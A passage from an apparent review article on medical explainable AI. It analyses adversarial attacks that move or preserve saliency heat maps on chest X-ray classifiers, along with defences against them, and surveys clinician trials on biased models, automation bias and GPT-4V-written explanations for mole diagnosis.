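| XRAI | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.83 |

When the attack was designed to keep the diagnosis, the AUROC stayed at 0.88 for both networks. One patient's predicted probability of atelectasis remained at about 58%, but the heat shifted towards the top right corner in all seven maps.

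Grad-CAM was the hardest method to steer, perhaps because its coarse grid cannot reproduce a sharp square, but its maps also changed the most from the originals. In Arun's pneumothorax test, the typical similarity between the Grad-CAM maps of two different patients was about 0.435. The manipulated maps were even less similar to the same patient's original map, although the two studies used different networks and images.

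The scores for similarity to the square are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues do not report how similar the maps were to it before the attack. An almost entirely dark map already matches most of a picture that is dark except for one bright square.

A doctor would probably notice this manipulation, because radiologists don't expect to find atelectasis in the corner of a radiograph. Someone who wanted to deceive the doctor would move the highlighted area somewhere plausible, such as the opposite lung. The study did not test such targets or show the manipulated maps to doctors to see whether their decisions would change.

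When the attack aimed to reverse the diagnosis, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5; at 0.01, the networks scored almost every patient with a finding lower than almost every patient without it. One patient's probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, while the maps kept a similarity of more than 0.76 to the originals. The researchers report similar conclusions for a third network, which classified brain tumours on MRI.

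### How visible the changes were

Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations very small but do not quantify them in the article, so readers cannot compare them with the ordinary noise of an X-ray machine or the perturbations in other studies.

The evidence that people would miss the alterations comes from two radiologists who co-wrote the study. They first practised on 150 labelled pairs, each with an original radiograph and an altered copy, and then had to pick the altered image in 270 new pairs. The radiologist with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years was right in 63 (23.3%).

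Guessing would give about 135 correct answers for the 270 pairs. The experienced reader's result is close to that, but the less experienced reader's is far too low to come from guessing. Either the less experienced reader could leave a pair undecided, which the article does not specify, or this reader saw a difference and mistook the altered image for the original, which would mean the changes were visible. The researchers suggest that the gap between the two readers may reflect clinical experience, but this is doubtful because the experienced reader did no better than chance.

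The test was easier than clinical practice in one respect, because doctors normally see a radiograph without the original beside it. If radiologists struggle to pick the altered image from a pair, they are unlikely to recognise it on its own.

### What counts as a failure of the map

Zhang and colleagues want heat maps to be sensitive, meaning that they change when the diagnosis changes substantially, and robust, meaning that they stay the same when a harmless change to the image does not affect the diagnosis.

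They summarise both with the prediction-saliency correlation, which is the correlation across all radiographs between how far the prediction changed and how far the map changed. It was at most 0.26 when they reversed diagnoses and at most 0.13 when they moved maps, and they consider only values above 0.5 high.

However, a correlation ignores the size of the changes. If the predictions for three radiographs change by 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their maps change by 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009, the correlation is 1, although the maps have hardly changed. If an attack keeps every prediction almost constant, there is also little variation in the predictions for the maps to correlate with. The AUROC and the similarity scores are therefore better evidence than the correlation.

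The first condition is also too strict for some methods. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so its gradient map stays the same however much a perturbation changes the score. The map is still correct, because it shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and that sensitivity has not changed. A Grad-CAM map can also stay the same if the perturbation adds only evidence against a finding, which Grad-CAM leaves out.

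In both cases, a doctor cannot rely on the heat map to look odd when someone has tampered with the diagnosis.

The second condition is reasonable, but the experiment tested it in a worst case. The definition refers to random changes to the image, while the experiment used changes computed to alter the heat map. Ordinary variation between scans might affect the maps much less.

### Why the answer can stay put while the map moves

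Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, set out what an attacker wants. The altered image should look like the original and get nearly the same prediction, but its explanation should match one that the attacker has chosen. As a constrained optimization, this is

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(E(x+\delta),\,T\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(x+\delta)-f(x)| \le \tau, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

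where $x$ is the radiograph, $\delta$ the perturbation, $f$ the network's output and $E$ the heat map. $T$ is the map the attacker wants, and $D$ measures how far the actual map is from it. The tolerance $\tau$ limits how much the output may change, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much any one pixel may change.

A function of two inputs is enough to show why a small perturbation can meet all these conditions. Let the output be the larger of $a$ and $b$:

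$$f(a,b) = \max(a,b)$$

At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1.00. A small change in $a$ would change the output but a small change in $b$ would not, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but now only $b$ affects it, so the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has moved the whole attribution from $a$ to $b$ without changing the output.

Neural networks contain many such switches. The ReLU is itself a maximum, $\max(0, z)$, and a network such as ResNet-152 applies it to very many intermediate values per image. A perturbation that flips enough of these switches can redirect the gradient while the effects on the output cancel out.

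According to Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) changed explanations with small perturbations but did not aim for any particular map. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) then reproduced chosen target maps and explained the effect by curvature, which can be pictured on a hillside. Someone who walks along a contour line stays at the same height, and the steepest way up is always at a right angle to the path. On a smooth slope this direction turns slowly, but where the contour line bends sharply, a few steps turn it a long way. The contour line $\max(a,b) = 1$ has a square corner at (1, 1), and the step from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes round it.

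For a smooth function, two approximations express the same idea:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

The vector $\nabla f$ is the gradient, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature, which is how the gradient changes from place to place. If $\delta$ is at a right angle to the gradient, the term $\nabla f^{\top}\delta$ is zero and the output hardly changes. The gradient still changes by $H\delta$, which can be large where the curvature is strong. An image of 224 by 224 pixels can change in 50,176 independent directions, only one of which is along the gradient, so the attacker can choose from many changes that barely affect the diagnosis.

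The second attack uses the first approximation in reverse. It takes a step along the gradient, which changes the output quickly but leaves a gradient map the same if the curvature in that direction is weak.

Different explanation methods respond differently to the switch between $a$ and $b$. With zero as the starting point for integrated gradients and as the replacement for missing inputs in the Shapley calculation, the attributions are:

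| Method | $a$ and $b$ at (1.00, 0.99) | $a$ and $b$ at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.00 |
| Shapley values | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.495 and 0.505 |

In this small example, integrated gradients are no more stable than the plain gradient, because $a$ is the larger input along the entire path from zero to (1.00, 0.99). Exact Shapley values hardly change, because they also account for what each input would add without the other. Faster approximations for neural networks may not be as stable.

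Every attribution in the table is correct, because the gradient at each point shows which input the output responds to there. A manipulated gradient map can likewise be faithful to the network for the altered image. But a doctor takes the map as the reason for the diagnosis in general, while the gradient describes only how the network behaves for images almost identical to this one. The doctor still has to rely on the map even if the fault arguably lies with the network, which responds to different pixels in two images that look identical to a person.

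### What an attacker has to know

Zhang and colleagues designed their attacks using the weights of networks they had trained themselves. A hospital's supplier normally keeps its weights private, so they also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype, whose inner workings they could not see. They computed perturbations on three of their own networks and gave the altered radiographs to the prototype, hoping the perturbations would work on it too.

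The effect was much weaker. The prototype's average AUROC for four findings fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its heat maps stayed above 0.88. The researchers conclude that the maps could be irrelevant to the output. The averages give this only limited support, because the maps should stay stable if most patients' predictions barely changed. The printed examples are more worrying, since some probabilities changed a lot while the maps changed little. The researchers did not try to move the prototype's heat map to a chosen place.

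Two other attacks don't need a similar network, but neither was tested on medical images. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues worked with everyday photographs. Their method uses only the probabilities and the explanation that a model returns for each image, and improves the perturbation by trial and error. The altered images kept their original labels, but their explanations resembled those of unrelated photographs. For one of the networks, guided backpropagation was about ten times more resistant than the other methods. This may not be an advantage, since Adebayo's randomization tests showed that guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on what a network has learned.

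The method may query the model up to 50,000 times for one image. If a hospital's system took a second per query, that many queries would take almost 14 hours, and the system's log would contain tens of thousands of nearly identical requests. The attacker also needs the explanation in numerical form, but a doctor's screen may show only a coloured overlay.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) replaces the long search with a single step. Its attack changes the explanation but doesn't aim for a particular map. It too was tested on everyday photographs, where it altered explanations considerably more than random noise of similar strength did. A transformer was more vulnerable than an older kind of network. Stronger versions of the attack changed the explanation more but also made the image less like the original, and the changes made by the strongest could be quite visible.

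| Attack | What the attacker uses | Images | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, own networks | The network's weights | Chest radiographs and brain MRI | Map moved to a chosen place, or diagnosis reversed |
| Zhang and colleagues, commercial prototype | Three networks of their own | Chest radiographs | Diagnosis changed for some patients, map similar |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | Outputs and explanations, up to 50,000 queries | Everyday photographs | Map made to match a chosen one |
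| Pesce and colleagues | Outputs and explanations | Everyday photographs | Map changed, but not to a chosen one |

In these experiments, only attackers who had the model's weights moved the heat on a chest radiograph to a place they chose. The results on photographs suggest that attackers may not need the weights, but radiographs differ from photographs in ways that could make the task easier or harder. Radiographs have no colour and look similar across patients, and the details that distinguish diagnoses can be faint.

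### Who would do this in a hospital

An attacker might change a diagnosis to get paid for an unnecessary treatment or to hide a missed disease. Zhang's second attack suits this purpose best, because the heat map still looks normal and gives a reviewer no reason for suspicion.

The motive for changing only the heat map is less obvious than the motive for changing the diagnosis. Pesce and colleagues imagine a patient whose corrupted data still produce the right diagnosis but a different explanation, so the clinician infers the wrong cause and prescribes the wrong treatment. A surgeon who took a biopsy from the place marked on an altered heat map could miss the tumour. A competitor or a disgruntled employee might also want to make a good product look unreliable.

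To perturb an image, an attacker would have to change it between the scanner and the model. A radiographer, an administrator of the image archive or an intruder with a stolen account might be able to do this. But the same access would let them swap two patients' scans or edit the written report, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. A perturbation has the advantage that the radiograph still looks right to everyone who opens it. A model's maker can also build the model so that its explanations look harmless but don't show what it relies on.

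The clinical case in *EXIAA* is hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues report no real attack on a hospital's heat maps. Their experiments show that such an attack is technically possible, but not how likely it is. Attackers with this kind of access have simpler options, so ordinary weaknesses in the network or the method probably produce heat maps that mislead doctors more often than attacks do.

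### Smoothing the explanation

If sharp bends make explanations easy to manipulate, one defence is to round them off. A smooth version of the maximum is

$$f_\beta(a,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(e^{\beta a} + e^{\beta b}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the function close to the real maximum, and a small one makes it smoother. The switch from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) then has these effects:

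| Function | Attribution of $a$ before | Attribution of $a$ after | Output at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real maximum | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| $\beta = 100$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.003 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.064 |

With $\beta = 10$, the attack has almost no effect. Smoothing makes the explanation more stable but somewhat less faithful, because it now describes a function that differs from the model. At (1.00, 0.90), the real maximum does not change when $b$ changes slightly, yet the smooth version gives $b$ an attribution of 0.27. Developers could avoid this mismatch by also using the smooth function for the diagnosis, but they would then have to check that the network is still as accurate.

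SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies is another form of smoothing. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it gave slight protection on one network and none on the other. When they aimed the attack at SmoothGrad itself, its maps matched the square with a similarity of 0.82 on ResNet-152, compared with 0.94 for the plain gradient. On DenseNet-121, both methods scored 0.88. SmoothGrad also takes more computing time, because 50 noisy copies require 50 gradients instead of one.

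SmoothGrad was less affected when the attack targeted a different method. Altering radiographs to change the integrated gradients map also changed the plain gradient's map, which matched the square at about 0.9. SmoothGrad's map of the same images matched it at 0.27 on ResNet-152 and 0.34 on DenseNet-121, so a hospital that ran both methods would have seen two different maps.

Disagreement between explanation methods would be weak evidence of an attack, since Krishna's study found that they often disagree without one. Zhang and colleagues also warn that several methods can give consistent maps that are all unfaithful to the prediction, as happened when the team reversed diagnoses.

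### Training the network to resist

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the explanation. During training, software alters the images as an attacker would, and the network learns to give the correct diagnosis anyway. Training is slower because the software has to compute new alterations as the network changes. The resulting network is also often somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

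*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* describes networks adversarially trained on medical images. Six radiologists rated from 0 to 5 how well each network's heat maps guided them to the disease. They found maps from a standard network almost useless. They rated maps from adversarially trained networks higher, and the best came from a version with two sets of normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network.

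These ratings show that the maps became more plausible, but they don't measure whether the maps became harder to manipulate. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its diagnosis when an image changes slightly, so it should help against Zhang's second attack. The first attack exploits the curvature and leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so keeping the diagnosis stable doesn't prevent it. Adversarial training may also reduce the curvature, but finding out by how much requires trying to manipulate the trained network's maps.

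### Guarantees and their limits

A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size can change a result by more than a stated amount. For a gradient map, it follows from the curvature. If the curvature near the image is at most $L$ in every direction, then

$$\lVert \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\rVert \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

For the smooth maximum, $L$ is $\beta/2$. The step from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) has length 0.014, so with $\beta = 10$ the gradient can change by at most 5 × 0.014 = 0.07, and it actually changes by about that much. With $\beta = 100$ the limit is 0.7, which guarantees little for a gradient with entries between 0 and 1. The real maximum has no finite limit, because its gradient jumps.

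A bound of this kind covers every attack within its size limit, not only those that someone has tested. But a useful value of $L$ is hard to get for a network with over a hundred layers. The usual calculation assumes the worst case at every layer and multiplies the results, so the bound soon becomes too large to exclude anything. Developers can lower it by training smoother networks, again with a possible loss of accuracy. Even a tight bound guarantees only that the map is stable, not that it describes the network correctly.

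### Checking the image instead of the map

Hospitals can also protect the radiograph by having the scanner attach a digital signature, a code computed from the exact pixel values and a secret key. Before the model runs, software checks that the code still matches the image. Changing a single pixel makes the check fail, so it detects perturbations of any size, no matter how much the attacker knows about the network. The check does not change the explanation or the accuracy of the diagnosis.

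The difficulties with signing images are mainly organisational. Image archives may compress, crop or convert radiographs, and each of these harmless changes also breaks the signature, so the hospital has to keep the signed original for the model or sign the image again after every permitted change. Signing also can't protect an image before the scanner signs it, and it fails if the attacker can use the key.

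A signature cannot make a fragile heat map reliable on an unaltered radiograph. That requires tests of the model itself, and Zhang and colleagues propose using their perturbations as one such test before a model goes into use. A developer with the model's weights can run the full test, but a hospital without them can only try perturbations made on another model, as the researchers did with the commercial prototype. A weak effect may then mean that the model is robust or only that the perturbations did not transfer.

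## Clinicians given a biased model and its explanations

A heat map can protect a patient from a faulty model only if a clinician notices something is wrong and rejects the model's advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians do this, using deliberately biased models and heat maps meant to make the bias obvious.

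### How the researchers built in the bias

The participants were 457 clinicians from 13 American states, all physicians, nurse practitioners or physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Their median age was 34. Each read up to nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. A vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be causing the problem. A patient could have more than one of them.

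The first two vignettes came without AI and measured each clinician's baseline. The next six included a model's estimate for each disease, with a standard model used in three vignettes and a biased one in the other three. According to The Hospitalist, the ninth came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague instead. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the estimates alone and 226 to see heat maps as well.

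The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, and each clinician saw one of them. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high probability of heart failure. The third always reported COPD when the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. In each case, the standard model provided the estimates for the other two diseases.

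Such a model is sometimes right by accident, because some 85-year-olds do have pneumonia. A clinician who recognizes the bias should therefore ignore the model's estimate rather than reverse it. Her accuracy would then return to its baseline.

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps for patients over 80 highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. The team expected clinicians to notice this and had registered the hypothesis that heat maps would partly restore their accuracy.

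### How much of the harm the heat maps removed

Accuracy was the number of correct assessments divided by all assessments, with three assessments per vignette. Adding each reported change to the baseline gives the last column:

| Condition | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
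| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

Jabbour and colleagues put the difference between the last two rows at 2.3 points (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). The share of the harm that the heat maps removed is therefore

$$\frac{2.3}{11.3} \approx 20\%$$

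The difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. If the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, the heat maps may have done anything from making the harm almost a quarter worse to removing almost two thirds of it. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the observed difference is 0.9 standard errors from zero. If heat maps had no effect, about 36% of such experiments would still find a difference at least this large in either direction.

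Given the trial's results, heat maps could recover several points of the accuracy that clinicians lose when a model is biased, but a full recovery is very unlikely. Clinicians who saw the maps were still clearly less accurate than they had been without any AI.

The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without heat maps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. The researchers had built the models to always report a disease in some group of patients, so the models could produce false alarms in that group but could not miss a case. Heat maps did little to improve specificity.

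With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more than those who did not. This difference is also small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures.

### Why clinicians did not reject the advice

One possible reason is that the maps were uninformative. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121's maps nearly always concentrated on the chest, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. The biased model's maps, by contrast, were off target by design, so the clinicians had a visible sign that something was wrong.

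But an odd heat map is a useful warning only if correct predictions rarely come with one. When DenseNet-121 correctly flagged a finding at Stanford in Chapagai's study, the hottest point of its heat map lay outside the outlined disease in 31% of cases. A clinician who has seen misplaced heat maps alongside correct diagnoses has some reason to dismiss the next one.

The maps also could not directly show the real basis for the model's output. Age and body mass index have no location on an X-ray, so a map can mark only their visible signs, such as thin bones. The image filter, like blur, affects the whole picture. Clinicians had to infer from the coloured area that the model was responding to something other than the disease.

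Clinicians may have been too unfamiliar with heat maps to do so. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants were the people who make treatment decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the maps better. Lack of radiology training is unlikely to be the whole reason, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment whose researchers suggest that internal and emergency medicine physicians may benefit most from AI help with images, but also warn of blind over-reliance in this group.

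Another possibility is that the clinicians rushed. In a later survey by the same group, participants were told to expect nine similar cases to take about 20 minutes, or little more than two minutes each. Someone working at that speed may barely look at the map. Survey answers cannot show whether a clinician overlooked the map or misread it, but eye tracking can help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a device recorded the gaze of intensive-care physicians as they examined six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed treatment.

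The clinicians showed automation bias, in that they followed wrong advice and did worse than they would have without it. But calling it automation bias does not explain why the heat maps failed to stop them. The clinicians also had reason to follow the model, because its other estimates were reasonably accurate.

Random assignment isolates the effect of adding heat maps, and the comparison with the standard model shows that the harm came from the biased advice, not AI advice in general. The design also largely rules out the explanation that the biased model's maps looked normal. It cannot separate the effects of unfamiliarity, haste and automation bias, because the researchers did not vary training, time or the clinicians' tendency to defer. They could have told a third group in words that the model was reacting to the patient's age. If that group's performance had recovered, the heat maps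 would have been the problem; otherwise, clinicians would seem to defer even to a model they know is faulty.

### Hiding the wrong advice

If clinicians cannot recognise bad advice, software could withhold it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, using the same diagnostic task but no heat maps. One group saw all of the model's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so no real system could do this so well.

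They measured whether clinicians gave the right treatments, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. For the predictions that the software identified as potentially harmful, the results were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment withheld from patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

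Hiding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points lost. The clinicians stopped overtreating, but they still undertreated more patients than they had without AI. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Diseases with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily.

This matters for heat maps because people hope that clinicians who see an absurd map will set the prediction aside and decide as they would without AI. Here the software set the prediction aside for them, but their decisions still differed from those they would have made without AI.

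Wrong predictions lowered scores by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. The drop was 12 points for clinicians who had never used such a tool and 9 for those who had. When the software hid the predictions, the experienced group recovered fully, while the inexperienced group regained only 3 points. Familiarity may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the differences between these groups for significance.

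Another proposed remedy, recommended by Hatherley and colleagues, is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the model's. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. In the final block, physicians who formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

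The result is evidence against the remedy, but it comes from one laboratory task in which the AI failed unusually abruptly, and 38% of the participants were still in training. It does show that physicians can fail to notice even when an AI has become completely unreliable. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in a dermatology experiment did best with the prediction alone, and that explanations shown before people had formed a view increased their reliance on the AI.

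### Annotated brain scans

The best recent evidence for visual explanations comes from a trial on bleeding inside the skull, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and described in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026). An earlier version appeared as *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

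Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced readers (other physicians and medical trainees) each examined head scans of 50 patients. They read the scans three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer alone, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Correct advice with annotations improved accuracy with an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who was right on 80% of scans without help, that would mean being right on about 88%. However, Yesil makes clear that this compares annotated advice with no AI at all. Part of the improvement must come from being given the right answer, so the figure does not measure what the annotations added.

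The better evidence for annotations is that they reduced underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. Gaube and colleagues found that annotations also improved performance and confidence, particularly on the more difficult scans with bleeding. Readers did not become faster, perhaps because they took time to check the marked areas.

Underreliance caused more errors in this trial than overreliance on wrong advice, partly because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. With 50 scans and an AI that is right in 80% of cases, a reader has 40 chances to reject correct advice and 10 to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejected a tenth of the correct answers and accepted a third of the wrong ones would make about 4 errors from underreliance and 3 from overreliance.

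Other studies suggest that doctors often underuse AI. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Their average accuracy rose by only two percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious problem than following bad advice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray triples a radiologist's estimate of the odds of disease, and the AI's prediction alone would also triple it. If the AI responded to the same shadow, the odds should still only triple, but a radiologist who treats the two as independent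 multiplies them by nine. A heat map over the shadow could help her notice the overlap, but she could also mistake it for confirmation.

### What differs between the trials

The trials of Jabbour and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Respiratory failure | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Radiologists, other physicians and trainees |
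| Task | Judge three possible causes from the history, tests and an X-ray | Decide whether a scan shows bleeding |
| AI's errors | A systematic bias in half of the AI-assisted vignettes | Wrong advice in 20% of cases |
| Explanation | Heat maps of the X-ray | Annotations on the scan |
| Effect of the explanation | No clear protection against biased advice | Less rejection of correct advice |

A radiologist can check an annotation on a brain scan by looking for blood at the marked spot, even if the mark doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. But when a patient has respiratory failure, the X-ray is only part of the evidence, and a clinician can't tell from a highlighted rib whether the patient has pneumonia.

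The form of an explanation can affect clinicians' diagnoses even when the task stays the same. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that in Spitzer's experiment with radiologists, step-by-step reasoning from a language model led to the best diagnoses, while a list of alternative diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

The AI's accuracy matters because an explanation can raise readers' average accuracy just by making them more compliant. Suppose that explanations persuade readers to accept the AI's answer in an additional 5% of cases, whether it is right or wrong. Over 1,000 scans, readers using an AI that is right 80% of the time would gain 40 correct diagnoses and lose 10. If the AI were right only 20% of the time, they would gain 10 and lose 40. To show that an explanation helps readers tell good advice from bad, a trial has to report the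 explanation's effect separately for correct and incorrect advice. In the lung-lesion experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, heat maps helped radiologists both when the advice was correct and when it was incorrect. Jabbour's trial found no clear benefit of heat maps when the advice came from a biased model.

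## Written explanations of diagnoses, given to patients and physicians

Readers of a heat map must work out for themselves what mattered in the marked area, while a written explanation names a feature, such as an irregular border. However, the model may never have used that feature, and readers cannot tell this from the text.

Xu and colleagues compared written explanations with other kinds in two online experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. They released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) covers the journal version and gives the same main figures as the preprint. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's last author, was also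 the first author of the 2021 paper that called current explainable AI a false hope.

### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was always right about ten and wrong about two, close to the classifier's real accuracy. Each participant saw one of four displays throughout: the prediction with only a confidence figure, a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images, or a few bullet points written by GPT-4V.

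With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The preprint gives these changes in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 23.2 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 24.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 27.9 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 34.5 |

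The last column shows how much more accurate people were when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This gap was 11.3 points wider with written explanations than with the bare prediction (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6). Neither the extra benefit of right advice (p = 0.183) nor the extra harm of wrong advice (p = 0.108) was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, but the sizes of the benefit and harm are uncertain.

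Whether this is good for users depends on how often the AI is right. Let $p$ be the share of right predictions. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation gains 4.8 points when the AI is right and loses 6.5 when it is wrong, so it comes out ahead if

$$4.8\,p > 6.5\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, if } p > 0.58$$

The model was right in 83% of the experiment's cases, which is why the written explanations had the best overall result. If a phone app were right about only half of its users' photographs, and they trusted it just as much, the explanations would do more harm than good.

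With AI, people's overall accuracy improved mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They judged harmless moles correctly 11.1 percentage points more often, but melanomas only 0.5 points more often, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, a far higher share than among moles people photograph at home, so the balance of errors would differ in practice.

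Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a patient who arrives at the clinic convinced of a wrong AI diagnosis. The experiment makes this scenario plausible, though it did not follow anyone to a clinic. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Orson Xu, the study's first author, would prefer tools that help patients prepare observations and questions for the doctor.

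### How good the explanations were

Three dermatologists rated every heat map, set of similar images and text from 1 to 5. They scored correctness, meaning how accurate the explanation was about the skin in the photograph, and informativeness, meaning how much it could support a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues measured the dermatologists' agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

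Here $P_o$ is how often two raters gave the same score and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for informativeness. If chance alone would produce agreement in 30% of cases, two dermatologists would have agreed on correctness in about 59% of cases and on informativeness in about 56%.

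The researchers averaged the three scores and counted an explanation as high quality if its average was at least 3 on both scales. With this much disagreement, other dermatologists would probably have sorted some explanations differently. The two kappa values pool all three kinds of explanation, so they do not show whether texts were harder to judge than heat maps.

The ratings tentatively suggest that lay people could not tell a good text from a poor one. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised accuracy about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. When the AI was wrong, high-quality texts lowered accuracy 12 points more than high-quality heat maps did. A text can correctly describe a mole's uneven colour and still argue for the wrong diagnosis, so a text that scores high for correctness can still mislead.

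### A text written for another model's answer

GPT-4V received only the photograph and the diagnosis, so its texts could only by coincidence describe how the classifier reached that diagnosis. The prompt was "Explain to a lay person the reason for this diagnosis", even when the diagnosis was wrong.

The prompt also told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that starts with asymmetry, border and colour. GPT-4V was told to skip criteria without visible evidence, list only those it was certain of, and write nothing else. Readers therefore saw only signs that supported the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the tone more confident. Asking for evidence for and against the diagnosis might have misled fewer people, but the text would still not have described the classifier.

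How much such a text should change a reader's mind depends on whether GPT-4V can argue as well for wrong diagnoses as for right ones. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid \text{text})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{text}\mid \text{right})}{P(\text{text}\mid \text{wrong})}$$

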